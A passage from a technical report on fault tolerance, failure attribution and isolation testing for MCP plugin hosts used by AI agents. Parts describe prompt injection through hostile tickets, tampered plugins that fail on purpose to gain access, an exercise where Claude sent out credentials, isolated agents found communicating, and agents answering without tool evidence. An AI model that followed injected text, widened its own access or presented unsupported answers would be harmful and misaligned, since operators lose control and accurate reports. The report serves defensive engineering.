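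### Model size, frameworks and unsupported answers

The larger model was no better at tolerating faults. It kept about the same share of its normal score as the smaller model, and it finished 91.1% of its runs under faults, while the smaller model finished 95.6%. About half of that gap existed without faults, and the rest could be chance. The uncertainty is wide enough that a larger size could still moderately help or hurt fault tolerance.

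Comparing two models from one family is not enough to establish whether scale helps. Both are far weaker than the best current models, and a stronger model might recognise a permanent denial and stop. Iannillo and colleagues also ran them on one computer with room for only 16,000 tokens of context, which may have hurt the larger model more because it writes longer outputs. The result does show that choosing a model with more parameters is not a safe substitute for handling errors properly in the host.

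The frameworks differed more clearly in what the agent did after a failed call.

| Framework | Runs finished under faults | Tried another tool | Tried the same tool again | Stopped calling tools and answered | Average faults per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain | 95–97% | 33% | 24% | 44% | 2.3 |
| MCP-Bench's own planner | 91–95% | 68% | 21% | 11% | 8.6 |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | 88–95% | 33% | 18% | 49% | 1.8 |

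MCP-Bench, the benchmark that supplied the tasks, has a planner that lists new tool calls every round, so moving to another tool is its natural next step. The other two frameworks let the model finish at any time by writing an answer. LangChain agents lost the least quality, by a little under one point on the ten-point scale. That difference is barely significant in one comparison and not significant in the other. The planner also encountered far more faults because it made more calls. Iannillo and colleagues treat the advantage as suggestive, which seems right.

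Some agents answered without any evidence from the tools. In 27 of the 450 runs with faults, the judge found the answer at least fairly good but the use of tools almost entirely inadequate. One agent converted units from memory without calling a tool and scored 9.8 for fulfilling the task. Faults were not the main cause, since the same thing happened in 21 runs with MCP-Injector idle and in 16 without it. Only the OpenAI framework showed an increase, from three runs to nine, which could be chance.

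If a unit-conversion tool fails, the agent may do no harm by answering from memory, but release notes written without the tickets would mislead readers. The host should therefore record which required tools returned a result and mark the draft if any did not.

The scores also penalise behaviour that an operator would want. One agent explained that it could not use its map search and offered to try another approach, but it got zero on every measure because it had produced no answer from the tools. The drop from 8.08 to 3.23 therefore measures how much work the agents failed to do and does not distinguish an honest refusal from a wrong answer.

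The test omits or barely covers several kinds of failure. MCP-Injector does not return incomplete results, so it could not reproduce the ticket tool's paging bug. Only nine of the 1,905 faults that occurred were temporary or intermittent, too few to show whether agents recover from them. Every task used a single server, and a permanent fault affected all its tools from the first call onwards. The release-notes agent is more likely to lose one plugin while the other three still work, and the test does not measure how an agent copes with that.

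## Stopping one plugin's failure from spreading

When one plugin fails during a run, the others usually still work. The host can make things worse by repeating a call that already took effect, or by continuing as if nothing were missing. To avoid both mistakes, the host needs more information about the failure than most plugins report.

### A common failure record

An adapter is a small piece of host code, written for one plugin, that turns each of its failures into a record with the same fields. Suppose the team now wants the ticket tool to post a comment on every closed ticket, naming the version that contains the fix. The operator grants it a token that can post comments as well as read. If the reply to one comment never arrives, the adapter writes:

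```json
{
  "failed": "tickets.add_comment",
  "operation": "4.2.0/ticket-1832/released",
  "cause": "timeout",
  "effect": "unknown",
  "repeat": "after_check",
  "wait_seconds": "unknown"
}
```

The `effect` field records whether the call changed anything, and can be `none`, `partial`, `complete` or `unknown`. A true-or-false field would be dangerous because many programs treat a missing value as false. If it was unknown whether a comment had been posted, the host would conclude that it hadn't and post it again.

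The adapter should use the host's observations over the plugin's reports where it can, because a faulty or hostile server can falsely report that nothing happened. The table shows one failure for each plugin.

| Plugin and failure | What the adapter checks | Cause | Effect | Repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket tool: no reply to a comment | The comments on that ticket | `timeout` | `unknown` until the check succeeds | `after_check` |
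| File server: the process dies during a save | The container's records and the hash of the draft | `out_of_memory` | `none`, `partial` or `complete`, depending on the hash | `yes`, because each save replaces the whole draft |
| Web-fetch service: too many requests | The waiting time in the reply | `rate_limited` | `none`, according to the service | `yes`, after the wait |
| House-style skill: the checking script crashes | The exit status | `script_crashed` | `none`, because the script can only read | `no`, because the same draft would probably crash it again |

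The host has both the old draft and the text it sent to the file server to save. If the file on disk matches neither, the save stopped partway. The skill's adapter has to distinguish a crash from a draft that breaks the style rules, because many checking scripts exit with an error status in both cases. The skill's written instructions never return an error, so there is no record if the model ignores them.

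### Published proposals for structured errors

MCP has no standard fields for most of this record, as Mehan's audit found, and several groups have designed their own.

| Proposal | What an error contains | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| SERF | A category, whether to retry, timing and an ordered list of actions | Its predicted recovery rates are untested |
| AdCP, a protocol for advertising agents | A code, a recovery class (`transient`, `correctable` or `terminal`), the field at fault, a waiting time and a suggestion | Only AdCP software uses it |
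| Arcade, a framework for MCP servers | An error class, such as fatal, retryable or rate limit | The classes belong to one framework |
| rad.live, a media service | A common cause, a suggested action, related tools and a retry flag | Only its multi-step tools include these fields |
| Mehan's prototype | A cause code, a target, a recovery policy, a rule on repeating the call and any side effects | Only one implementation exists |

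AdCP is the most developed of these. According to Mehan, it also specifies where in an MCP reply a client should look for the error, and supplies test cases. But "transient" means only that the problem may go away, not that repeating the call is safe. A timeout is usually transient, yet the comment may already be on the ticket. Mehan's design covers this by stating side effects separately. His test client chose the right response for all 21 recorded failures, but that result was almost guaranteed because he had written the matching rules himself. The more useful part of his test suite requires the client to stop when it receives any of 17 malformed or unsafe errors.

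The flag in rad.live's *Error handling* is looser because it doesn't distinguish an identical retry from a new request. When it is true, the agent should repeat the call, "possibly with different parameters". The list of related tools also lets a plugin influence which tools the model calls next. That may be fine for a company's own plugin, but an adapter for a third-party plugin should discard the list.

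gRPC, a widely used system for calls between programs, keeps its retry rules out of the error altogether. Mehan notes that the retryable codes, attempt limits and delays are in a separate configuration. A host should do the same, so that a plugin can report what went wrong but cannot decide how often the host calls it. An open proposal would add a structured error object to MCP. Until something like it is standard, each plugin needs its own adapter.

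### Timeouts, retries and circuit breakers

A timeout keeps the host from waiting forever. Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation* (2026) recommends one for every request. The client may reset the timeout whenever the server reports progress, but it should also enforce a maximum total wait, since a faulty server could report progress indefinitely.

When a request times out, the client cancels it, but the server may already have finished or may be unable to stop. Akuma (2026), in *Deploying MCP 2026-07-28 servers on AWS*, warns that work can continue after a client disconnects, and so also limits each run to 60 seconds on the server.

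Badly matched timeouts can leave the host unsure whether a tool call took effect. Suppose the host waits 30 seconds for the ticket tool, while the tool's network library makes up to three attempts of 20 seconds each. The host may stop waiting during the second attempt, and the third may then post the comment. The host's limit should be longer than the total time the tool can take.

Retries help with brief faults, such as a dropped connection. Adobe recommends them only for temporary failures, with waits that grow after each attempt. The host might wait up to one second before the first retry, up to two before the second and up to four before the third. It should choose each wait at random within its limit so that agents do not all retry at the same time.

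Only one layer should retry. If the network library, the ticket tool and the host each try three times, one comment can cause

3 × 3 × 3 = 27 calls.

If the model then requests the same comment three times, the total reaches 81 calls. These calls are most likely when the ticket system is already overloaded. The host is usually the best layer for retries because it has the failure record and can check whether the comment exists.

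The host should set a fixed limit on retries rather than leave it to the model. In Mehan's test, the smaller of two models chose to repeat a failed request unchanged in 24 of 105 decisions, which led to 48 useless calls. The larger model did so once. Current agents should do better, but a fixed limit works with any model.

With a circuit breaker, the host stops calling a plugin after, say, five transport failures in a row and immediately returns a record with the cause `circuit_open`. A minute later it allows one trial call. If the call succeeds, normal service resumes; otherwise, the host waits again. Each plugin needs its own breaker, or a broken web-fetch service could block access to the tickets. The breaker should count timeouts and crashes but not invalid arguments or policy refusals. Otherwise, a hostile ticket that led the model to make bad calls could shut off a healthy plugin.

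A slow plugin can also block calls to other plugins before its breaker opens. If the host can run ten calls at once and the web-fetch service hangs on all ten, calls to the file server have to wait. A separate limit for each plugin, such as three calls at a time, prevents this.

### Lost replies under the current MCP revision

In earlier revisions of MCP, a client that lost its connection to a remote server could reconnect and collect the messages it had missed. The July 2026 revision removed this feature. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes*, the request is now lost if its response stream breaks, and the client must send it again with a new ID.

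This is harmless for a tool that only reads, but a tool that writes may already have done the work. Because the second request has a new ID, the server cannot use the ID to recognise it as a repeat. Under Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026), a server must also treat a closed stream as a cancellation and should stop work as soon as is practical. The original request may therefore have finished, stopped halfway or never started, and the broken connection does not indicate which.

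Suppose the ticket tool runs as a remote server and posts 10,000 comments over a year, and 2% of the calls take effect but lose their replies. A host that blindly retries will post about

10,000 × 0.02 = 200

duplicate comments. Some of the retries will lose their replies too, which adds about four more. Each duplicate may also send an email to everyone following the ticket.

The rule sets no deadline for resending the request, so the host can first check whether the comment is already there. If it is, the host should not resend the request, even though a literal reading of the rule would require it.

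MCP's Tasks extension, which grew out of a proposal by Bansal and Chang (*Tasks*, 2025), offers another option for slow operations. The server returns a handle that the client uses later to request the operation's state and result. If one of those later replies is lost, the client can safely ask again, because the request changes nothing. But the reply containing the handle can also be lost, which leaves the client with no handle to ask with.

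### Idempotency keys and state checks

Some writes are idempotent, meaning that repeating them has no further effect. Saving a complete draft is idempotent, but posting a comment is not, because repeating it leaves a second comment. A tool's name doesn't reliably show whether it is safe to repeat. In a talk at an MCP developers' conference, Munjal described a tool called `ensure_user` that also replaced the user's API key on every call, so three retries locked out three integrations. MCP lets servers describe a tool's behaviour in annotations, but it requires clients to treat these as untrusted unless they trust the server.

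An idempotency key makes a non-idempotent call safe to repeat. MCP does not enforce idempotency, as the US National Security Agency points out in NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), so the key has to be an ordinary argument of the tool. Akuma's sample server handles it as follows:

1. The client sends a key with the call.
2. The server looks in its ledger for the same client, tool and key.
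3. If it finds no entry, it does the work and stores the reply. Both happen in one database transaction, so neither can exist without the other.
4. If it finds an entry with the same arguments, it returns the stored reply without repeating the work.
5. If it finds an entry with different arguments, it returns a conflict error.

AdCP uses nearly the same scheme and marks the stored reply as a replay.

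Step 3 works in Akuma's server because the work and the ledger share one database. The ticket tool writes to an outside ticket system, so it could post the comment and crash before updating its ledger. The ticket system itself has to accept the key to close this gap. Ledger entries also expire, after 15 minutes in Akuma's configuration, so a retry the next morning would count as new.

The host should create the key from details that identify the call's purpose, such as the version, the ticket number and the word "released". Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, instead hash the agent's identity, the type of action, the arguments and a rounded timestamp. A retry then gets a new key, and could post a duplicate, if the rounded timestamp has changed or the model has slightly reworded the comment. If the wording changed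 but the key stayed the same, Akuma's server would report a conflict.

If a service does not accept keys, the host can check the resulting state before it repeats a call. For the ticket tool, it looks for a comment from its own account that names the right version. The check must be able to return "unknown", because some services take a while to show a recent change. If the plugin itself may be at fault, the host should query the ticket system directly, since a check through the plugin relies on the plugin's own output.

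| Mechanism | Failure it handles | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout | A plugin that never replies | Whether the call took effect |
| Limited retries with growing waits | A brief fault | Permanent faults, and duplicates if the call writes |
| Circuit breaker | A plugin that keeps failing | A single lost reply, or a wrong result that looks normal |
| Idempotency key | A lost reply to a write | Services that ignore the key, and retries after it expires |
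| State check | A lost or misleading reply | Changes that are not yet visible |

### How well checking before a retry works

Mansoor and colleagues tested this approach in a simulator. They call a tool atomic if its reply always correctly shows what changed, and they created four failures in which the reply does not: a timeout after the server received the request, a change that is slow to appear, a partly completed action, and a conflict with somebody else's change. After an unclear reply, their software waits, checks the state, and repeats the call only if the check shows the action did not happen.

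An agent based on Google's Gemini Flash-Lite activated customers and recorded invoices, with 25 runs for each combination of task, fault level and method. The baseline agent was instructed to retry without checking and not to use idempotency keys.

| Task and fault level | Runs with repeated actions, blind retry | Runs with repeated actions, checking first | Tasks completed, blind retry | Tasks completed, checking first |
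|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer, low | 20% | 0% | 92% | 100% |
| Customer, high | 72% | 20% | 64% | 100% |
| Invoice, low | 32% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Invoice, high | 76% | 20% | 96% | 100% |

The reduction in repeated actions is large, and at the high fault level it is very unlikely to be due to chance. But a fifth of the runs at that level still repeated an action, probably in part because the check sometimes read an outdated state. The completion rates also overstate how well the runs went. The customer task calls for exactly one welcome message, but the formal success condition covers only the customer's status and activation date, so a run that sent the message twice could still count as a success.

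A second test compared retrying blindly, checking before retrying, and checking without ever retrying. The version that never retried completed about 80% of tasks and repeated actions in 20% of runs. Checking before retrying completed 72% of tasks and repeated actions in 28% of runs, while blind retries completed 58% and repeated actions in 42%. The gap between the two versions that checked may well be chance, but retries clearly added little once the agent was checking. For a write such as the ticket comment, it is therefore reasonable to check whether the comment is there and, if it is missing, report that to the developer instead of posting it again.

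The published algorithm also returns "failure" if the state is still unknown after the last attempt. A host should keep the value `unknown`, because a later step that receives "failure" may repeat an action that already happened.

The study used one model, two tasks and hand-written checks, so its percentages will not carry over to real services. Other 2026 work tests agents' recovery more broadly. Mehan lists seven benchmarks, including AgentCheck, which injects 12 kinds of MCP fault and compares five agents.

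### Rollback and its limits

If a failed call has already changed something inside the sandbox, the host may be able to undo the change. A transactional sandbox ensures that each action either completes or leaves no changes behind. Rashidi reports that one such design intercepted every high-risk command and rolled back every failed action in its developers' own tests.

Rollback needs a checkpoint, a saved state to return to, and saving one has usually been slow. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) found that a typical step changed only about 0.005% of an agent's files and 12.2% of its memory, so the system saves only the changes. For files, it freezes the current layer and adds an empty one on top to collect new changes. For memory, it keeps a paused copy of the running process. It restores both together because a process restored alone might rely on files that are no longer there.

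DeltaBox takes 10.83 milliseconds to save a checkpoint, which it does while the agent waits for the model. A rollback takes 1.86 milliseconds on average, or 9.29 if DeltaBox has discarded the paused copy of the process and must rebuild it from disk. In the same tests, the sandbox E2B took about 1,070 milliseconds to save and 425 to restore. Dong and colleagues built DeltaBox mainly for agents that try many solutions and undo the bad ones, but it would also be fast enough for a host to save the state before every plugin call.

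Rollback cannot undo effects outside the sandbox. If the ticket tool has posted a comment, restoring its old state does not delete the comment or recall the emails that went out. A process that DeltaBox restores continues from the checkpoint with no record of what happened afterwards, so an agent that posted a comment after the checkpoint may post it again. The host should therefore keep its failure records and idempotency keys outside the sandbox, where a rollback cannot erase them.

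For remote writes, Dong and colleagues point to transactions run by the service itself, delayed output and compensating actions. Delayed output suits the release-notes agent best because the host can collect the ticket comments in a list and post them only after the developer has published the notes. A failure before then leaves nothing to undo. A compensating action, such as deleting a wrong comment, repairs the ticket, but the people following it have already read the email about the comment.

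### When to continue without a plugin

An agent can reasonably continue after a plugin fails if the remaining work is still useful and the reader can see what is missing. So it can finish without the web-fetch service but not without the change log. The same test applies when a plugin does not load.

A ticket tool that fails after 12 of 20 tickets is harder to handle. The 12 summaries are still worth keeping, but release notes that cover only those tickets look complete. The host should save the partial draft, list the missing tickets at the top and disable publishing until somebody has dealt with them.

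The host has to stop if a later step depends on a write whose effect is unknown. For example, if the file server times out while saving the draft, the checking script might approve the old version. Before running the script, the host should compare the saved file's hash with the draft's.

Developers should make these decisions in advance for each plugin and each task, because a model left to make them during the run may fill in the missing information from memory.

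### Why an error must not widen permissions

When the sandbox blocks a call, the host should never automatically retry it with more access, even though that is the quickest fix. A plugin largely controls its own errors, so a hostile one could fail on purpose to gain access. For the same reason, the host should never automatically respond to a failure by running the plugin outside its sandbox, switching to an administrator's token or handing the job to a more powerful tool. Yang and colleagues found that models already tend to turn to more powerful tools after errors.

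Retrying with more access also does not fix most failures, such as a lost reply or an overloaded service. If the first attempt did take effect, the retry repeats it and can do more harm because it has more access.

A host that always refuses will sometimes block legitimate work, because some manifests contain honest mistakes, like the omissions in those that Bühler and colleagues generated. This is the best argument for automatic exceptions. An automatic exception would avoid one failed run, but it would also leave in place a permission that nobody reviewed. If the host refuses instead, a person can see exactly what the plugin requested and correct the manifest once, and the correction then applies to every later run.

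The host can renew an expired token without asking, provided that the new token has the same rights as the old one. If the ticket system rejects the new token too, the adapter should record `access_denied` and leave the decision to the operator.

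## Finding which plugin caused a failure

An operator has to know what caused a failure before deciding whether to correct a manifest, replace a plugin or wait. Attribution means establishing which plugin, policy or model step was responsible. Suppose the release notes for version 4.2.0 leave out three tickets that the release closed. The omission could have at least six causes, each needing a different repair.

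| Explanation | How it could cause the omission | What record would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Tool fault | The ticket tool returns only the first page of results | The recorded reply lacks the tickets, but a direct query to the ticket system finds them |
| Outage | The ticket system was down when the agent asked for those tickets | Failed calls at that time, including calls from other programs |
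| Sandbox denial | The policy blocks a second server that stores older tickets | A denial in the sandbox's or proxy's log during that call |
| Tampering | Somebody altered the ticket tool so that it hides some tickets | A hash that differs from the lock record, or a connection to an unfamiliar address |
| Another plugin's text | The house-style skill asks for brevity, and the model drops minor tickets | The skill's text in the context, and complete notes when the model drafts without it |
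| Model error | The model read all the tickets and left three out anyway | Complete replies, and nothing in the context that encourages an omission |

A failure may have more than one cause. A paging bug may have cut the list short, and the model may then have missed that the change log lists more tickets than the tool returned. Timing is also weak evidence. *CARE* (2026), a design for improving customer-service agents, points out that a skill changed just before a failure did not necessarily cause it.

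An ordinary bug is worth ruling out early, even if the server reported no error. Owotogbe and colleagues mention servers that accept a setting and then ignore it.

### What to log for each call

A transcript of the run contains the model's messages and the tools' replies. It doesn't show which version of a plugin ran or what the sandbox blocked, so it can't separate most of the explanations in the table. The host needs its own record of every call, stored where no plugin can change it:

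```json
{
  "trace": "0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c",
  "call": "call-0417",
  "retry_of": "call-0415",
  "request_id": 31,
  "time": "2026-12-04T10:15:02Z",
  "plugin": "tickets",
  "plugin_hash": "sha256:9f2c...",
  "tool": "closed_in",
  "policy": {"version": 12, "decision": "allow"},
  "sandbox": {"exit": "still_running",
              "denied": ["files.tickets.example:443"]},
  "result": "tool_error",
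  "context": ["system:41ab...", "changelog:77e0...",
              "tickets.description:c05d..."]
}
```

The `plugin` field contains the name the operator gave the plugin, and `plugin_hash` links the call to the files in the lock record. For a remote server, the host logs the address and the hashes of the tool definitions instead.

The host needs its own call identifiers to link a retry to the first attempt, because a retry after a lost reply gets a new MCP request ID. According to Model Context Protocol, a call also gets a new ID when the client repeats it with information the server asked for. A client may reuse an ID once the earlier request has received its response.

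The policy decision and the sandbox's report are separate because they can differ. In this record, the host allowed the call, but the sandbox then blocked a connection the tool tried to make. If the process had stopped, `exit` would give the reason, such as `out_of_memory`.

The `context` field lists a hash for each text in the model's input when it generated the call. The host stores each text once, with restricted access, since tickets may contain customers' data. The host should also record the model's exact version and settings, because repeating the run requires both.

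### Trace context and server names

One run can involve the host, several servers and the services behind them, each with its own log. To help operators match the entries, Model Context Protocol reserves three fields in a request's metadata for OpenTelemetry, a widely used standard for collecting traces and logs:

- `traceparent` identifies the run and the operation that made the call.
- `tracestate` holds extra data for particular tracing products.
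- `baggage` holds labels that the application chooses, such as the release number.

A `traceparent` value looks like this:

```text
00-0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c-00f067aa0ba902b7-01
```

The `00` is the format version. The long string is the trace ID, which stays the same throughout the run, and the shorter one identifies the calling operation. The final `01` means that the caller is recording this trace. If the ticket tool passes the trace ID on to the ticket system, a developer can search all three logs for it.

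Cole (2025), in *Document OpenTelemetry Trace Context Propagation Conventions*, proposed standardizing the names of the trace context fields because traces would break if each program chose its own. These fields matter more now that the July 2026 revision has removed sessions, along with the session ID that could group related calls. The revision also deprecates MCP's logging feature and recommends OpenTelemetry or, for local servers, the standard error stream, according to Model Context Protocol.

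Trace context links records but doesn't guarantee that they're accurate. A server can ignore the trace ID or attach it to a false entry. Whoever runs the server can also read the fields, so the host should keep confidential labels out of `baggage`.

Servers should include their name and version in the metadata of each result, but the protocol does not verify what they report. A tampered ticket tool would keep its old name, and two unrelated servers may share one. Under the specification, the name is for display, logging and debugging, and should not be used for security decisions. The host should log the reported name and version as unverified, next to the name the operator assigned. An unexpected version number is then a useful clue, though a matching one does not prove that the plugin is unchanged.

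### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, the ticket tool has returned "connection failed", and the operator is considering three explanations. There may be an outage. The policy may be too strict, because the ticket system has moved its attachments to a server that the manifest doesn't list. Or someone may have altered the tool to contact their own server.

From past experience, the operator starts with probabilities of 60% for an outage, 30% for an over-tight policy and 10% for tampering. Bayes' rule updates these by multiplying each one by its likelihood, which is the chance of seeing the evidence if that explanation is true, and then scaling the results so that they add up to 100%. For the outage, the message gives

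(0.6 × 0.5) ÷ (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.30 ÷ 0.62 ≈ 48%.

The operator then finds a denial in the sandbox's log and updates again.

| Explanation | Start | Likelihood of the message | After the message | Likelihood of a logged denial | After the denial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outage | 60% | 0.5 | 48% | 0.01 | 1% |
| Over-tight policy | 30% | 0.9 | 44% | 0.99 | 86% |
| Tampering | 10% | 0.5 | 8% | 0.8 | 13% |

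The message alone leaves an outage and an overly strict policy about equally likely. The denial practically rules out an outage, but it makes tampering more likely, because the policy also logs a denial when it blocks a tampered tool. If the operator opened access after every denial like this one, about one time in eight a tampered tool would get the connection it was altered to make.

The operator has to use the destination address to distinguish between the remaining explanations. If the blocked address belongs to the ticket system's new attachment server, the manifest needs correcting. The operator should confirm this in the ticket system's documentation, not the plugin's. If the address is unfamiliar, tampering becomes the leading explanation once such an address is about seven times more likely under tampering than under an over-tight policy. A matching content hash would then rule out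 a later change to the files, but not a backdoor in the version the operator approved.

Operators rarely know these likelihoods so exactly, and the calculation assumes that only one of the three explanations is true. Its conclusion about the denial is still fairly robust, because it depends mainly on a denial being very unlikely in an outage and likely in the other two cases.

### What the log cannot show

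Skills are the hardest plugins to identify as the cause of a failure. According to Noma, as reported by Help Net Security, an operator can see a skill load and see the agent's later actions, but can only guess which instruction led to a particular action. In the release-notes agent, an operator can confirm from the log that the request for brevity was in the context when the model wrote the draft, but can't tell whether the model dropped the three tickets because of it.

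The operator can't see the code running on a remote server. If the web-fetch service returns an altered page, the log contains only the altered version. The operator can fetch the page by another route and compare the two, but a difference might only mean that the site changed the page between fetches.

Claude Cowork's virtual machine appears as a single opaque process to the security software on an employee's computer. Anthropic lets administrators export the event logs afterwards, which helps them investigate but doesn't let them monitor activity live.

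A log of calls may not reveal that hostile text has steered an agent. Anthropic warns that such a log shows only a successful, authorised call. This is the best reason to record the context as well, because an investigator can then find the planted text, although something else has to prompt the search. Anthropic prefers to inspect tool results before the model reads them, which a small, fast model can do.

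### Automatic attribution

Reading logs is slow, so researchers have tried giving a language model the record of a failed run and asking what went wrong. Much of this work uses Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failures from 127 systems of cooperating agents, introduced in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025). For each run, three experts labelled the agent that made the decisive error and the step where it occurred, defined as the earliest step whose correction would have led to success. The labelling took about 84 hours, and the experts were unsure of 15–30% of their first answers.

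In 2025 the best method for finding the agent responsible for a failure was right 53.5% of the time, and the best for finding the step was right 14.2% of the time. Results have improved a great deal since then. The table lists the benchmark's short and long runs separately. The short runs come from automatically generated systems, while the long ones all come from Microsoft's Magentic-One and average 29 steps.

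| Method | Agent, short runs | Step, short runs | Agent, long runs | Step, long runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1% | 19.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4o, reading the whole log (2025) | 51.1% | 13.5% | 53.4% | 3.5% |
| EMFA, with GPT-4o (2026) | 66.7% | 50.0% | 74.1% | 32.8% |
| BLADE (2026) | 66.7% | 54.0% | 58.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, asked directly (2026) | 61.9% | 46.0% | 78.6% | 39.3% |
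| Claude Opus 5, asked directly (2026) | 66.7% | 50.8% | 82.1% | 35.7% |

EMFA, from *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026), traces how an error spreads from step to step and looks for loops in which agents make no progress. The figures for the Claude models come from *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026). Its percentages imply only 63 short runs and 28 long ones, so Opus 4.8's lead over Opus 5 at identifying the step in long runs amounts to a single case. Even so, a current model with a plain prompt seems to do about as well as an elaborate method built on an older model. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports similar overall results, 72.3% for the agent and 50.0% for the step, from a method that filters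 out irrelevant steps before attribution.

*BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) is the most relevant to plugins because it distinguishes where information came from and where it went wrong. In one failed run, a program correctly found that the US presidents' birthplaces farthest apart are Braintree and Honolulu, but a later agent misread the result as Honolulu and Quincy. Tracing the wrong answer back to its source would lead to the program, which had made no mistake. BLADE therefore also checks whether each step used its source correctly. Adding these checks to the traced connections raised step accuracy by 2.4–3.4 percentage points.

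Accuracy is much higher on failures that researchers created by planting an error. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a simple ranking program on the words in each step. It found the exact step in 90.9% of 6,257 planted failures but in only 27.1% of 218 natural ones. Having fewer natural failures to train on may explain part of the gap, but planted errors are probably also easier to recognise. Planting an error can also leave traces. Guo and colleagues found that a progress record revealed the altered step in 636 of 811 runs with planted errors, so they removed such fields before testing.

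High scores can also come from the way people label failures. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, show that always naming the last step was right 67–96% of the time on some sets of runs. In most of those failures the agent had given up, and the label marked the point where it did. Of 596 failures they checked by replay, only 66 (11.1%) had a step after which success was no longer possible. They recommend reporting how far a method beats the best rule that ignores the content. Such rules reach only 12–16% on Who&When, so recent scores there reflect real skill.

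A failure may not have a single correct attribution. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 289 expert-labelled logs in which one failure can have several valid attributions.

An operator can use these methods to decide where to look first, but not to assign blame in a single case. They are more dependable over many failures: in the 2025 tests, all three correctly identified the agent that made decisive errors most often in the long runs, even though they usually named the wrong step. The benchmarks measure how well the methods identify agents and steps, not plugins, policies or altered files, so the methods may be less accurate for those. For a sandbox denial or a changed hash, the host's log is better evidence than a model's reading of the transcript.

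A model that reads logs also reads any hostile text in them. After the exercise in which Claude sent out a file of credentials, Anthropic staff shared the prompt on Slack, and someone pointed out that some internal agents read Slack. Staff added a unique marker to the thread so they would notice if an agent picked it up.

### Replaying a run with one plugin removed

Reading a record can show that a plugin's text was present before a failure, but not that the failure depended on it. To test that, the operator has to run the agent again without the text. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that any claim about what in an agent's history caused its behaviour needs this kind of evidence, or an estimator validated against it. For the house-style skill, the test works as follows:

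1. Restore the agent, its files and its plugins to a saved state just before the skill's instructions entered the context.
2. Continue the run several times with nothing changed.
3. Continue it equally often without the instructions.
4. Compare how often the notes omit tickets.

The replays should use recorded replies or test copies of the outside services, so that none of them posts a real comment.

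Suppose that 14 of 20 unchanged replays omit tickets, but only 2 of 20 do when the skill is removed. The skill then causes most of the omissions in this situation, and something else causes the rest. If 14 of 20 replays omit tickets in both groups, the skill is probably not the cause. Removing one instruction at a time can narrow the cause further.

Removing text isn't always the right change. Without the change log the agent can't write the notes at all, so leaving it out would reveal nothing about whether it contained an error. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe four other changes:

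- **Correct the text.** If the notes improve when a correct reply replaces the ticket tool's faulty one, the faulty reply mattered.
- **Replace it with neutral text of the same length.** This checks that the content mattered, not just the amount of text in the context.
- **Keep the text but change its apparent source.** In one experiment they cite, this change alone raised the rate at which models corrected wrong claims by 23–93 percentage points.
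- **Add the suspect text to a run that did not contain it.** If the run now fails, the text can cause the failure.

All of these methods test only the effect of the plugin's text in the context. Editing the context doesn't undo changes the plugin made to files or retrieve data it sent. To test the plugin's whole effect, the operator has to restore the state from before it ran and keep it from running. If two plugins return the same planted request, removing only one changes nothing, so the operator also has to try removing both.

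A replay is useful only if it reproduces the original conditions, and replays may match each other without doing so. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools failed at random, and used a fixed program to choose the actions so that no model could add variation. The restored copies always agreed with each other, but they differed from the original run in nine of the 24 states when 5% of tool calls failed, and in 20 when 20% failed. The saved state omitted the position in the sequence of random numbers that decided which calls failed. Restoring that position removed every difference. An operator should therefore compare an unchanged replay with the original run, not just with another replay.

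Models that run on a provider's servers often give different answers to the same input, so exact replay may be impossible. The operator then has to measure how often the failure occurs over many runs, which makes the test slower and more expensive.

Few researchers run such tests. Pakhomov and Nijkamp used language models to classify 41 papers on agent failures. The models identified at most three in which researchers restored a working state partway through a run and continued the same agent from it. EMFA's final step, for example, is to prompt a model to judge whether correcting a step would have prevented the failure, without running anything.

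*CARE* recommends varying the model, the written instructions and the tools separately where replay is feasible. If the cause still isn't clear, it keeps the label "unknown" or lists several causes. The release-notes team should do the same, because if they blame the model for a broken ticket tool, they could rewrite its instructions to work around the bug instead of fixing the tool.

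## Testing whether the isolation works

An agent does its ordinary work just as well without a sandbox or a permission check, so people may not notice when one is missing. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had been communicating. The operator therefore has to test each boundary by trying to cross it.

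### Seven acceptance tests

The operator writes down the pass condition for each acceptance test in advance. These seven tests use harmless stand-ins, such as a fake key and a command that only creates a marker file.

| Boundary | What the tester does | Pass condition |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | Opens a project whose hooks, settings and start commands would each create a marker file or contact a test server, and leaves the trust dialog unanswered | No marker file exists and the test server has received nothing |
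| Lock record | Changes one byte of a plugin's files, then one word of a tool's description | The host refuses the plugin in the first case and withholds the tool in the second |
| Files and secrets | Puts unique strings in files and environment variables outside the plugin's grants, then searches for them from the plugin's process | The process finds none of them |
| Network | Tries to reach an undeclared test server from the plugin's process, with and without the proxy | The test server receives nothing |
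| Context | Adds an instruction to a ticket asking the agent to read a decoy file | The other plugins receive the same calls as without the instruction |
| Failure | Kills one plugin during a call | The other plugins answer their next calls, and the agent reports what is missing |
| Sandbox startup | Prevents the sandbox from starting, then requests a call | The plugin's code does not run, and the host logs a refusal |

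The tester should run the file and network tests directly from the plugin's process. A model asked to run them may refuse, and the refusal would look like a pass even if there were no sandbox.

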